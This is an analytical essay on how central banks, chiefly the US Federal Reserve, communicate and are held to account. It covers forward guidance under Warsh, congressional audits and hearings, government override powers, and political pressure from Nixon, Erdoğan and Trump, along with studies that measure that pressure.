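The Fed's press conferences now last about 30 minutes instead of the usual 45, according to the Vietnamese news report *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất tại cuộc họp* (Báo Hà Tĩnh). Warsh has committed to holding them after meetings at least through 2026 (Kitco News, *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee*, 2026).

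The Fed will still meet eight times a year, but it will vote on interest rates less often. The meeting on 26 and 27 October 2027 will deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote and no statement. Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. One forecaster quoted in The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* calculated that this could leave twelve weeks between rate decisions, though the Fed can act between meetings in an emergency. Warsh said it was "not obvious" yet what the Fed would disclose after a strategy meeting.

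Withholding guidance may raise interest rates. The rate on two-year government debt rose from 4.05% before the June meeting to 4.16% the day after. George Pearkes, a market strategist, told AP that mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a percentage point higher without guidance. But two days of trading is weak evidence, and the increase could also be explained by the projections of nine officials, who had just forecast a rate rise by the end of the year.

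The more serious complaint is that Warsh has cut back on explaining the Fed's reasoning as well as on giving guidance. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, said after the June press conference that he was no closer to knowing how the committee thought about policy (Mint's *Warsh overhauls how the Fed talks and keeps markets guessing on rates*). In October Warsh said that the Fed would learn a lot before its December meeting, but he did not explain what news would justify a rate rise, which he could have done without promising anything. His argument about market prices supports saying less about future decisions, but not about past ones.

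### Putting disclosure into law

Warsh could make these changes because most of the Fed's disclosure is a matter of custom. In December 2025, before he took over, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego and the Republican senator Thom Tillis introduced the Fed Forward Act to write much of it into law. According to their announcement, carried in InsuranceNewsNet's *Gallego, Tillis Introduce Bill to Promote Transparency and Public Trust* (2025), the bill would require:

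- a meeting of the rate-setting committee at least every eight weeks, where the law now requires only four a year
- a statement after every meeting, with information about the future direction and level of interest rates
- a press conference after meetings, at which the chair takes questions
- minutes within three weeks of a decision
- a financial stability report twice a year, and a public review of the Fed's monetary policy framework every five years

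The June 2026 statement would have broken this law because it contained no guidance. A strategy meeting that ended without a statement would also break it. The rules on minutes and press conferences seem sensible because they would stop a chair from withdrawing explanations when they become awkward, while leaving the committee free to set whatever rate it liked.

Requiring forward guidance is a worse idea. A committee that did not know what it would do next would have to invent a view or write something too vague to be useful, and the experience of 2021 shows how harmful a confident view can be. Congress could instead require the committee to explain each decision and say what would change its mind.

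## Oversight by legislatures

In most democracies, the legislature is responsible for questioning the central bank about what it publishes and acting on the answers. The table lists the main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | How officials explain their decisions | Embarrass them in public |
| Audit | Internal records, contracts and conflicts of interest | Publish criticism and recommend changes |
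| Confirmation | A nominee's record, finances and views | Refuse the appointment |
| Budget | Spending and staffing | Cut funds or attach conditions to them |
| Override | Where the government and the bank disagree | Replace the bank's decision for a time |
| Rewriting the law | Nothing by itself | Change the bank's goals and powers, or abolish it |

Few legislatures have all six of these powers. The US Congress does not control the Fed's budget and can overturn an interest rate decision only by passing a law. The British Parliament cannot veto appointments to the committee that sets interest rates.

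### Questioning

Twice a year, the Fed must send a written report to one committee in each house of Congress and testify before both committees. Since 2010 its vice chair for supervision has also had to testify twice a year on bank regulation. The Congressional Research Service points out that monetary policy is technical and that Congress has no expert body whose job is to evaluate it. A well-prepared chair can therefore get through a hearing without a difficult follow-up question.

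Witnesses who think an answer could lead to prosecution will also say less, whatever the motive for prosecuting them. In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over Jerome Powell's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee about building renovations. Powell, then the chair, called this a pretext for punishing the Fed over interest rates.

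In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee questions several of the Bank of England's rate-setters at a time, and each must defend their own vote. This makes disagreements harder to hide than in Washington, where the Federal Reserve chair normally testifies for the whole rate-setting committee. The Treasury Committee also questions new appointees but cannot block them. In 2000 it opposed Christopher Allsopp, but the chancellor, Gordon Brown, appointed him anyway.

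Questioning by legislators can still force an official to resign. In 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the committee that she had followed the Bank's code of conduct, but she had not declared that her brother worked for Barclays, which the Bank regulates. The committee reported that she fell short of the standard required, and she resigned the same day. Embarrassment was enough to remove her because her fault was simple and personal, and a bad forecast rarely reveals such a clear fault.

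*Central banks in parliaments* (2020), by Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet, used software to analyse hearings of the Fed, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank from 1999 to 2019. The topics of the hearings depended most on the bank's legal objectives, but legislators talked less about price stability when unemployment was high. The tone was more negative when inflation was further from its target. Legislators therefore seem to pay attention to whether the bank is doing its job. Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's 2022 book on British committees found that hearings on monetary policy were less partisan than those on taxes and spending. Neither result shows that the questions were hard to answer or that officials changed anything afterwards.

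### Auditing

"Audit the Fed" is a misleading slogan, because outside accountants already audit the Fed's financial statements every year. The dispute is about the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress and judges how well they work. The law kept the GAO out of the Fed entirely from 1933 to 1978. A 1978 law then admitted it but closed off four areas, which the U.S. Code's *Title 31* still lists:

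- dealings with foreign central banks, foreign governments and international lenders
- deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy
- transactions that the rate-setting committee directs
- discussions among governors and staff about any of these

That leaves bank supervision, the payment system and much else. The Federal Reserve counts 17 GAO projects involving it that finished in 2021.

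After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the GAO audit some of the Fed's previously exempt activities. A 2009 law covered the Fed's emergency help for individual companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended this to wider lending programmes. For those programmes, the GAO may check the accounts and internal controls, and assess whether the collateral protected taxpayers, whether the Fed favoured some borrowers and how it chose contractors. The GAO is not allowed to judge whether the lending was good policy.

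The 2010 act also ordered an audit of the Fed's emergency lending during the crisis, which had peaked at more than $1 trillion. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) noted that earlier audits had reported no significant accounting problems, but it found weaknesses in contracting and in rules on conflicts of interest. The regional banks had awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million, and eight of the ten largest were awarded without competition. The New York Fed's rules did not specifically bar staff from investing in certain firms that were receiving emergency help.

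The GAO made seven recommendations and now lists six as implemented. The seventh asked the board to write down which emergency decisions the regional banks must refer to Washington. The GAO cannot force the Fed to act, and when it last asked about that recommendation, in June 2021, it received no new information.

The Congressional Research Service thought the audit revealed little the Fed had not already published. It also criticised a widely quoted table that appeared to show that the Fed had lent $16 trillion. The GAO had added up every loan regardless of its length, so a bank that borrowed $1 billion overnight and renewed the loan daily for a year would count as borrowing $365 billion. By the broadest measure, the Fed never had more than $1.6 trillion in loans outstanding.

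### The bills to audit monetary policy

Members reintroduce bills to remove the remaining limits in almost every Congress. The House passed versions in 2012 and 2014, and in January 2016 a version failed to get the 60 votes needed to proceed in the Senate. Rand Paul and six other Republican senators introduced the *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025*, and a Senate committee has held hearings on it.

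Supporters say that legislators can't oversee what they don't understand. A former Senate Banking Committee staffer, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that Congress understands monetary policy less well than almost any other subject, and that the GAO exists to inform Congress. Supporters do not necessarily want politicians to set interest rates. *House Report 114-692*, on an earlier version of the bill, called independence from the executive branch an essential safeguard. Supporters argue that because Congress gave the Fed its power, it may examine how the Fed uses it.

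Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, objected that the audits would bring "real-time second guessing of policy decisions". Her predecessor, Ben Bernanke, warned that even the appearance of congressional influence would weaken confidence in the Fed. The St. Louis Fed's *Is the Fed Audited?* adds that, unlike financial audits, audits of policy decisions have no clear standards.

The lack of standards is a weak objection, since the GAO evaluates many policies on which experts disagree. Yellen's point about timing is stronger. Members of Congress can request a GAO audit at any time, so a committee that disliked a rate rise in March could penalize the officials responsible by having investigators interview them before they voted again in April. A bill that the House passed in 2015 would have made such penalties automatic. It would have required the Fed to adopt a mathematical rule for interest rates,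 and any departure from the rule would have triggered an unrestricted audit and a summons to testify.

Congress could get most of the information while putting much less pressure on the Fed if the GAO had to wait five years, until the meeting transcripts were public. The bills would instead require a full audit within a year of becoming law.

### The budget

Most US agencies need Congress to approve their spending each year, and legislators use this to influence what the agencies do. The Fed pays its own costs, mostly from interest on the bonds it owns. It therefore does not have to worry that raising rates will lead to staff cuts the following year, but Congress also has no routine way to question how the Fed spends money.

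Some legislators have tried to treat monetary policy separately in the Fed's budget, as they would in its audits. A 2016 House bill would have put the board's spending under annual congressional control, except for spending on monetary policy. In 2025 Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, proposed cutting the pay of board staff who do not work on monetary policy to 70% of what another bank regulator pays. Neither proposal became law, and both would have required separating monetary policy from the Fed's other work, which is difficult.

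Congress has still taken money from the Fed. Three laws since 2015 have reduced the surplus that the Fed may keep, to help pay for other programmes, and the cap is now $6.825 billion. That amount is small relative to a balance sheet of several trillion dollars, but the laws show that the security of the Fed's finances depends on Congress.

### Overriding the central bank in public

In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the law lets ministers overrule the central bank. Parliament's main role is to make sure that they do so openly.

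| Country and law | What the government may do | How it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998 | Direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances | The order goes to Parliament and lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it |
| Canada, 1967 | Give the governor a specific written directive for a fixed period | The government publishes the directive and sends it to Parliament |
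| Australia, 1959 | Decide the policy itself if it cannot reach agreement with the bank | Parliament receives the order and a statement from each side |
| New Zealand, 1989 (since replaced) | Replace price stability with another goal for up to a year | The government publishes the order and sends it to Parliament |

No government is known to have used any of these powers to change monetary policy. A minister who did would be blamed for any inflation that followed, the governor might resign, and alarmed investors could demand higher interest rates on government debt. The laws require any use of the powers to be public because a minister who pressed the governor privately would face none of these risks.

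Canada gave its government the power to overrule the central bank after a dispute in which nobody was clearly responsible for monetary policy. In 1961 the government wanted to remove the bank's governor, James Coyne, whose policies it thought too tight, but it also maintained that it was not responsible for monetary policy. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his job vacant. The Senate heard him and rejected the bill, and he resigned the same day. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government must be able to overrule the bank, but only openly. Since then, a finance minister who does not overrule the governor has in effect accepted the bank's policy.

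These powers may have gone unused because they deter misuse, because they are irrelevant, or because, as in Lohmann's model, central banks give way before ministers have to act. Australia offers some evidence that they matter. In September 2024 the Greens demanded that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, use his power to cut interest rates in return for their votes on a reform of the central bank. He refused. An official review had recommended abolishing the power, but the reform that passed that November kept it. A government with such a power has to keep explaining why it is not using it, which makes responsibility clearer but also gives opponents of high interest rates an obvious target.

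### Why Congress keeps the Fed dependent

Congress could abolish the Fed or run it much more closely, but it has done neither in over a century. *The Myth of Independence* (2017), by the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel, argues that the arrangement suits legislators because they depend on the Fed to manage the economy and to take the blame when things go wrong. The Fed in turn needs Congress for its powers and political support, so it cannot stray far from what legislators will tolerate.

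Binder and Spindel describe a recurring cycle in which legislators blame the Fed for a crisis and then rewrite the law that governs it, often giving it more power and more duties to explain itself. After the Depression, the 1935 reform strengthened the board in Washington. The 2010 reform limited rescues of single firms and ordered the audit, but it also gave the Fed more authority over large financial companies. Legislators introduce more bills about the Fed when the economy is doing badly and lose interest when it recovers.

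The history of the audit bills fits this account. A House member can vote for an audit, criticise high interest rates to constituents and count on the Senate to stop the bill. If Congress directed monetary policy, voters could blame its members for the next recession. But a legislator who believed in independence would also leave interest rates alone, so the votes cannot show how much of the restraint is self-interest.

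Congress can still change the Fed's mandate by law, which is its strongest tool of oversight. In May 2026 a House committee approved the Price Stability Act, which would end the Fed's dual mandate by dropping the employment goal, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on bank supervision, fighting scams* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

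### The Senate in 2026

The Senate did more to protect the Fed from the president in 2026 by withholding its consent to nominees than by asking questions. After the Justice Department began its criminal investigation of Powell, the Republican senator Thom Tillis vowed to block every Fed nominee until it ended. Republicans had a 13–11 majority on the Banking Committee, so his defection alone would produce a tie. Tillis was retiring and had little to fear from his party's voters. In April the prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, said she would drop the case, and Tillis lifted his hold that weekend, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate panel advances Trump’s pick for Federal Reserve chief*. The committee then approved Kevin Warsh's nomination as Fed chair on a party-line vote.

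Tillis got a concession that no hearing had produced, but it was limited. Pirro said the investigation could resume if the Fed's inspector general found evidence of wrongdoing, and Tillis had given up most of his leverage once the Senate confirmed Warsh.

A promise made at a confirmation hearing has the same weakness, since senators cannot withdraw their consent if the nominee later breaks it. Warsh told the Senate committee that Trump had never asked him to commit to cutting rates. He also said that elected officials do not particularly threaten independence by stating their views on interest rates (Meenan, 2026, *Fed Chair Nominee Kevin Warsh Appears in Confrontational Hearing Before U.S. Senate*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called him a "sock puppet" of the administration. The Fed's rate-setting committee, which Warsh chairs, raised rates that September, which is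 evidence against her charge so far.

In November Democrats won control of the Senate, and Warren is set to chair the committee. Trump has appointed three of the seven governors and needs a fourth for a majority. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, a Democratic Senate could refuse to fill Lisa Cook's seat even if Trump removes her. But the new Senate does not sit until 3 January. If Trump dismissed Cook straight after her hearing on 14 December, and the courts let him, Republicans would have less than three weeks to confirm a replacement.

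Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, suggests that Powell and two governors appointed by Biden, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson, may now feel freer to leave early because the Senate can block unsuitable successors. But the Senate cannot make governors stay, and if two of the four whom Trump did not appoint left without being replaced, his appointees would have a 3–2 majority on the board. They would still be outnumbered on interest rates, where five regional bank presidents also vote, but they could control bank regulation and the approval of new regional presidents.

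### The dispute over the regional banks

Control of the board also matters for a plan to consolidate the regional banks' operations, which Christopher Waller, a governor Trump appointed in his first term, announced in April 2026. Each of the twelve banks runs its own information technology, personnel, finance and purchasing departments. Waller wants to put these under common leadership that reports to the board, and perhaps move some of the work to cheaper cities or outside contractors. The regional banks employ about 20,000 people, and the Fed already plans to cut that number by 10% over two years. According to American Banker's *Fed's Waller calls for consolidating regional bank operations*, Waller said that the number of banks and their presidents' role in setting interest rates would not change.

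In a letter of 1 July, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Warren told Waller to stop. She argued that the Federal Reserve Act gives day-to-day control of each regional bank to its president and directors, and gives the board only powers of oversight, such as approving salaries and suspending officers. She said that reorganising the system on this scale was a matter for Congress. She also suspected Waller of trying to please Trump by weakening regional presidents who had resisted pressure to cut rates.

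Her legal argument is more persuasive than her theory about his motives. A regional president who can't hire or manage much of the bank's staff has lost some of the control that the act grants, even if every regional president agreed to the change. But Waller says he has pushed for the change since 2022, before Trump returned to office, and saving money on twelve payroll departments is a sensible aim. In December 2025 the board had also unanimously reappointed all eleven regional presidents who were up for new terms, which does not look like an attempt to control them.

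Warren's most useful question was whether Waller had hinted that the board might reject the budgets of regional banks that refused to take part. Congress gave up the power to pressure the Fed through its budget, but the board may still have that power over the regional banks.

She asked for answers and documents by 16 July, including the legal analysis, the minutes of Waller's committee and estimates of the savings. She had no power to make him reply because she was in the minority party, but as chair she will be able to call him to a hearing and, with her committee's support, subpoena the documents.

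## Political pressure on central banks

Legislatures oversee central banks mostly in public, through hearings, audits and votes. Presidents and ministers more often apply pressure informally, nearly always to get lower interest rates.

Political pressure is an attempt to change a central bank's decision by making its officials fear a penalty or hope for a reward. It differs from lawful direction, which is a government's use of its legal powers. A British chancellor who changes the Bank of England's inflation target is not pressuring the Bank, because the decision is the chancellor's to make and is made openly. Pressure also differs from criticism, such as a president saying that interest rates are too high, as long as officials who disagree face no consequences. The same statement becomes pressure if the president has just tried to dismiss one of them.

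| Channel | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Private persuasion | Richard Nixon's calls and meetings with the Fed chair, Arthur Burns | Almost none, though publishing a record of contacts would help |
| Public attack | Donald Trump's posts demanding lower rates | None, since politicians may say what they like |
| Loyal appointments | A Turkish governor who had written columns against high rates | Long, staggered terms and confirmation by a legislature |
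| Investigation | Subpoenas over Jerome Powell's testimony | The ordinary courts |
| Dismissal | Turkey's removal of three governors in under two years | For-cause removal that courts will enforce |
| Changes to the law | Decrees in 2018 that ended Turkish governors' five-year terms | A legislature or constitution that the government cannot bypass |

### Nixon and Burns

Nixon partly blamed rising unemployment for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. In March 1960, Arthur Burns, an economist and fellow Republican, had warned him of a downturn and urged looser credit, but President Eisenhower's cabinet rejected the advice. Nixon won in 1968 and nominated Burns to chair the Fed a year later. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman recalled the president telling Burns that he was counting on him to "keep us out of a recession" and laughing about "the myth of the autonomous Fed".

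Nixon secretly taped his White House conversations, and Abrams (2006) transcribed those about monetary policy in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*. Unemployment was near 6% when these conversations began, about a year before the 1972 election.

- On 10 October 1971 Nixon told Burns that he did not want to "go out of town fast". Burns replied that banks already had plenty of money to lend and that he could lose control of his board.
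- On 10 December Burns telephoned to say that the Fed had cut its discount rate, which it charges banks for loans, to 4.5%. He said he had done so partly to put the rate-setting committee on notice that he wanted more aggressive steps. Nixon told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little".
- On 14 December the committee voted unanimously for easier policy, though one member recorded "serious doubts" and another voted "reluctantly".
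- On 24 December Nixon and his budget director, George Shultz, agreed that it had been useful to discuss board appointments with Burns, so that he could see he did not have complete control.
- On 14 February 1972 Nixon told aides that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come around. Later that day he told Burns that he did not care what the Fed did in April, since by then it would be too late to affect the economy before November.

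The federal funds rate fell from 5.3% in October to 3.4% in February. Nixon's staff meanwhile leaked a proposal to enlarge the Federal Reserve Board so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and a false story that its chairman, Arthur Burns, wanted a large pay rise.

The Federal Reserve Act already protected governors from dismissal without cause, but this protection was irrelevant because Nixon never tried to dismiss Burns. He relied instead on friendship, party loyalty and control over who would join the board. The committee did not stop Burns either, although its members cast 22 dissenting votes between his arrival and the election, 20 of them in favour of tighter policy (Drechsel, 2026, *Political Pressure on the Fed*).

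It is less certain that Burns gave way. He doubted that tight money could still control inflation, and since May 1970 he had been calling for wage and price controls, which Nixon at first opposed. Once Nixon imposed them in August 1971, Burns could reasonably think that low interest rates would create jobs without raising prices much. Abrams concedes that nobody may ever settle the question. But Drechsel cites an estimate that in the last quarter of 1971 the Fed eased by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions explained. Both explanations could be true, since Burns may have found it easier to believe an argument that suited his friend Nixon.

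Inflation rose from 3.6% in 1972 to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. Easy money was only part of the cause. The government lifted its price controls during 1973, and oil prices roughly quadrupled that winter.

### Turkey's governors

The law governing Turkey's central bank used to give governors five-year terms. In July 2018, as the country moved to an executive presidency, government decrees removed that provision and let the president appoint governors alone. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors and replaced a fourth.

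| Date | What happened | Policy rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya and promotes his deputy, Murat Uysal | 24% | 17% |
| November 2020 | He replaces Uysal with Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister | 10.25% | 14% |
| March 2021 | He replaces Ağbal with Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former MP for his party | 19% | 16% |
| December 2021 | Kavcıoğlu completes four months of cuts | 14% | 36% |
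| October 2022 | Inflation peaks while the bank is still cutting | 10.5% | 86% |
| June 2023 | Erdoğan, newly re-elected, appoints Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raises rates | 15% | 38% |

Erdoğan said openly that he had dismissed Çetinkaya for not cutting rates when the government told him to. Ağbal lasted four months as governor. He raised the policy rate to 19% on a Thursday, Erdoğan dismissed him early that Saturday, and the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. His successor, Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high rates in a newspaper column but did not start cutting them until September 2021. In October, Erdoğan dismissed three more members of the rate-setting committee.

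By late 2022 interest rates were far below inflation. If prices had kept rising at the October pace, a bank that borrowed 100 lira from the central bank for a year at 10.5% would have repaid the equivalent of about 60 lira in purchasing power. Such terms make borrowing attractive, and the economy grew by about 11% in 2021.

Energy prices were rising everywhere, so Erdoğan's policy did not cause all of Turkey's inflation. But euro-area inflation peaked in the same month at about an eighth of Turkey's rate. The reversal took time to work. Erkan had raised the policy rate to 42.5% by the end of 2023, but inflation was still about 65%.

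Rogoff defended central bank independence on the grounds that a government needs time to repeal it and must do so in public. In Turkey, the president acted through public decrees but without that delay. He could remove a governor overnight, and neither parliament nor the courts stopped him.

### The United States in 2025–26

Trump demanded rate cuts throughout 2025. In July he argued with Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating its buildings while repeating his demand, according to a Reuters report in Business Day (2025). In August he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook. In September he put one of his economic advisers, Stephen Miran, on the board. Miran voted for easier policy at all six meetings he attended, and another member joined him only once, the Hindustan Times reported.

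The criminal investigation of Powell went further than anything Nixon tried against Burns. Powell responded publicly to the Justice Department's subpoenas of 9 January 2026 in a video two days later. In his *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), he accepted that no Fed chair is above the law but placed the subpoenas in the context of "the administration's threats and ongoing pressure".

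The for-cause rule limits only dismissal, so it does not protect central bankers from prosecution. Congress could not sensibly make them immune from criminal law, which leaves courts and legislators to judge whether a case is a pretext. Powell's claim alone does not prove that this case was one, but the way it ended supports him. Prosecutors dropped it in late April without charging him, after Senator Thom Tillis had blocked Fed nominees over it.

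That cleared the way for Kevin Warsh, who replaced Powell as chair in May. A departing chair usually leaves the board too, and Trump had threatened to fire Powell if he did not, according to AP. Powell stayed on as a governor, in a seat that runs to January 2028. He said he hoped the administration would go back to respecting the law and the custom of letting the Fed do its work. By staying, Powell also denied Trump a vacancy that would have given Trump's appointees a majority on the board.

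Trump has been gentler with Warsh. When the committee raised rates in September, he said he did not blame the new chair, but that Warsh should have voted against the rise. He has since blamed a "political" board. On 3 December he told reporters that Warsh had telephoned that morning to praise the economy, and he again urged lower rates. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him to praise strong US* (2026) notes that earlier calls between the two do not appear in the calendars the Fed publishes for Warsh. Powell disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and issued statements on what they discussed. Warsh could do the same, which would end much of the suspicion without affecting policy.

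The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has made an economic argument instead. Shortly before the September rate rise, he said that the president understood the power of the bond market. Pringle (2026) interpreted this as giving Warsh some leeway (*The bond market has taken down more governments than howitzers*). But in November Bessent told CBS's *Face the Nation* that a growing number of observers thought the Fed might tighten too much, and that financial conditions had already tightened considerably (Al Bayan, *بيسنت يحذر من مخاطر التشديد المفرط للسياسة النقدية على الاقتصاد الأمريكي*). Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, had just suggested considering a rise of half a percentage point.

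Taken alone, Bessent's remarks were criticism, since he gave reasons an economist could dispute and threatened nobody. But the White House was preparing a hearing on Cook's dismissal at the time, and Cook was one of the officials who wanted higher rates, so she had good reason to connect the remarks with the hearing.

### Measuring pressure

Drechsel went through the daily schedules of every US president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Some contacts may not involve pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession. To isolate pressure, Drechsel assumed that the burst of contacts in late 1971, when Nixon and Fed chair Arthur Burns met 17 times in each of two quarters, was mainly political. He then used a statistical model of the economy from 1933 to 2016 to find similar episodes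 in other years and estimate what followed them.

Pressure equivalent to ten extra contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by one percentage point at first and raises the price level by about 4% after several years. Half of Nixon's effort over six months would be 17 contacts. Scaling the 4% effect to 17 contacts gives a rise of about 7%, which matches Drechsel's estimate for the following decade and would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to inflation each year. He finds no gain in output or employment.

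Drechsel partly assumes that pressure raises prices, because he defines a pressure episode as one in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices go up. The data determine how large and lasting the increase is. The method also depends heavily on 1971, when Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed price controls. Drechsel checked this by estimating the effect of a general inflationary shock in that year, without the data on contacts, and found only a brief rise in prices. His main results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

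*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) covers 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. Binder read regular country reports written for businesses and recorded, for each quarter, whether they mentioned government pressure on the bank and whether the bank was resisting or succumbing. About 10% of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year. In a summary that runs to early 2019, Binder says that 39% of the banks faced pressure at least once and that over 90% of the pressure was for easier monetary policy.

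One study found that central banks with strong legal independence came under political pressure about as often as other central banks. Inflation was higher where there was pressure, but the study found no such link between inflation and legal independence. Weak courts and legislatures might produce both pressure and inflation, so this does not prove that one causes the other. The study also counts only pressure that analysts reported, so it misses the most successful kind, where a governor does what politicians want without being asked.

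Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies, including Turkey, between 2000 and 2024. They used news reports to decide which changes were politically motivated. After the politically motivated changes, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor held unorthodox views, by half a percentage point to one point within two years. Classifying the changes takes judgment, and a politically motivated change does not always lead to looser monetary policy. One of their clear cases of a political change is Argentina in 2015, where a new president installed Federico Sturzenegger, who later adopted an inflation target.

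Unlike Drechsel, Bolhuis and colleagues find that economic growth picks up after political interference, as it did in Turkey. In the theory of time inconsistency, easy money creates jobs only if people do not see the inflation coming. The findings may differ because Drechsel's strongest episodes come from the 1970s, when many people had learned to expect inflation. If interference brings a short boom, politicians have more reason to interfere than Drechsel's results suggest.

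*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) measures how investors reacted to Trump's tweets calling for looser monetary policy, mostly from his first term. It compares the prices of federal funds futures, which are bets on the Fed's future interest rate, just before and just after each tweet. The average tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If investors were choosing between no change and a cut of 25 basis points, the average tweet raised the probability of a cut by about one percentage point (0.26/25). The effects of all the tweets add up to 10 basis points for near-term bets and 27 for longer-term ones.

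Bets that would pay out before the Fed's next meeting barely moved, as one would expect if the tweets affected beliefs about policy. The average effect was eight times larger over a whole day, but other news also comes out during a day. Some tweets also contained news, since Trump often mixed complaints about the Fed with complaints about trade. Bianchi and colleagues reply that output and share prices rose, whereas bad trade news should have lowered them.

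The study shows that investors did not think the Fed was immune to pressure, but it does not show that the Fed complied. It also found that the Fed later set lower rates, perhaps because the Fed pays attention to market expectations. Pressure can also backfire. When George H. W. Bush's Treasury publicly pushed for easier policy, the Fed did not visibly change course, and its transcripts suggest that officials wanted to look independent.

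### Has the Fed complied?

Warsh voted for the September 2026 interest rate rise, which is evidence that he does not simply obey political pressure. In early December, investors expected another rise at the committee's meeting on 8 and 9 December.

A central bank can still give way partly, by raising rates later or less than it would have done otherwise. The Taylor rule gives a rough idea of how much room there is for this. It sets the interest rate at

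neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × (output gap)

The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and the output gap is how far output is above its normal level. With August's inflation of 3.7%, a neutral real rate of 2%, as in the original rule, and no output gap, the formula gives 6.55%. It gives 4.5% if the neutral rate is 1% and underlying inflation without the oil shock is 3%. The Fed's actual rate in October was between 3.75% and 4%, below both results.

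That gap might reflect pressure, but it might equally reflect a belief that the oil shock from the war with Iran would fade, in which case waiting was sound policy. The Fed's three rate cuts between September and December 2025 are just as ambiguous. They came soon after Trump tried to dismiss Cook, but unemployment had also risen to around 4.5%. The committee mostly chose smaller cuts than Miran wanted.

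Bond yields are a second test. The yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over ten years, plus a premium for risk. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the Fed will obey the president, and expect that obedience would lower short-term rates by one percentage point for two years and then, as inflation took hold, raise them by two points for eight years. The two-year yield would fall by 0.1 points and the ten-year yield would rise by 0.14. A fall in short yields combined with a rise in long yields is therefore a warning sign.

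A rise in long-term yields is only a warning, because large government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres could also cause it. Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds helps separate these causes, since fear of a compliant Fed should mainly affect the ordinary ones. But an oil shock also raises expected inflation, at least for a few years.

In November, around the time Bessent warned about tightening too much, investors reduced their bets on a December interest rate rise and bought government bonds. Al Bayan attributes these moves to a sharp fall in share prices on the Friday before Bessent spoke, when investors were selling shares in companies linked to the AI boom. Given that timing, the moves should not be read as a response to his warning.

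Better evidence will come from transcripts of the committee's discussions. According to the record of the December 1971 meeting, Burns told colleagues that some people were asking whether the Fed was deliberately frustrating the administration's plans. Transcripts of the 2026 meetings are not due until the early 2030s, so outsiders will not know until then whether anyone made a similar remark.

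## The democratic case against unelected power

Political pressure on a central bank is objectionable only if elected politicians should not be directing it. Some critics of independence think they should. Their argument has two premises:

1. People who make value-laden choices for a public should answer to it at elections.
2. Central bankers make such choices.

Central bankers do not stand for election, and the law stops politicians from instructing them. The democratic argument against this insulation has two premises. The first is that central bankers make value-laden choices, which depend on whose interests count for more and not only on facts. The second is that only elected politicians, or people they can instruct, should make such choices. If both premises are true, the insulation is illegitimate, meaning that citizens have no good reason to accept central bankers' authority, however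 well they use it.

### Must they answer at elections?

The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that America had no place for a central bank answerable "only to its own discretion". In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, Van ’t Klooster draws from this the principle that elected governments must be able to hold unelected experts to account and reverse their decisions. He rejects this principle because there are too few elected officials to make every political decision, and they often lack the time or knowledge to decide well. He also thinks a ban on delegation would restrict democracy, since voters who wanted an independent central bank could not have one.

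He considers this last point decisive, but it is not enough by itself, because a majority could also vote to let a committee set taxes for thirty years without making the committee democratic. Van 't Klooster therefore presumes that elected governments should control economic policy. Elections authorise them to act when people disagree, parties bring them information from many groups, and the next election makes them consider voters' interests. A government may delegate if it can show that better monetary policy is worth the loss of control.

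Samuelson's principle may not rule out even the Fed, because Congress can reverse any of its decisions by passing a law. (A treaty makes this much harder in the euro area.) Blinder, in *Is Government Too Political?*, defends the Fed partly on this ground. He compares Congress with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. But unlike Ulysses, Congress also bound people who had not yet been born when it created the Fed by law in 1913. Later voters can change that law only if both houses and usually the president agree, so it could outlast its public support by decades.

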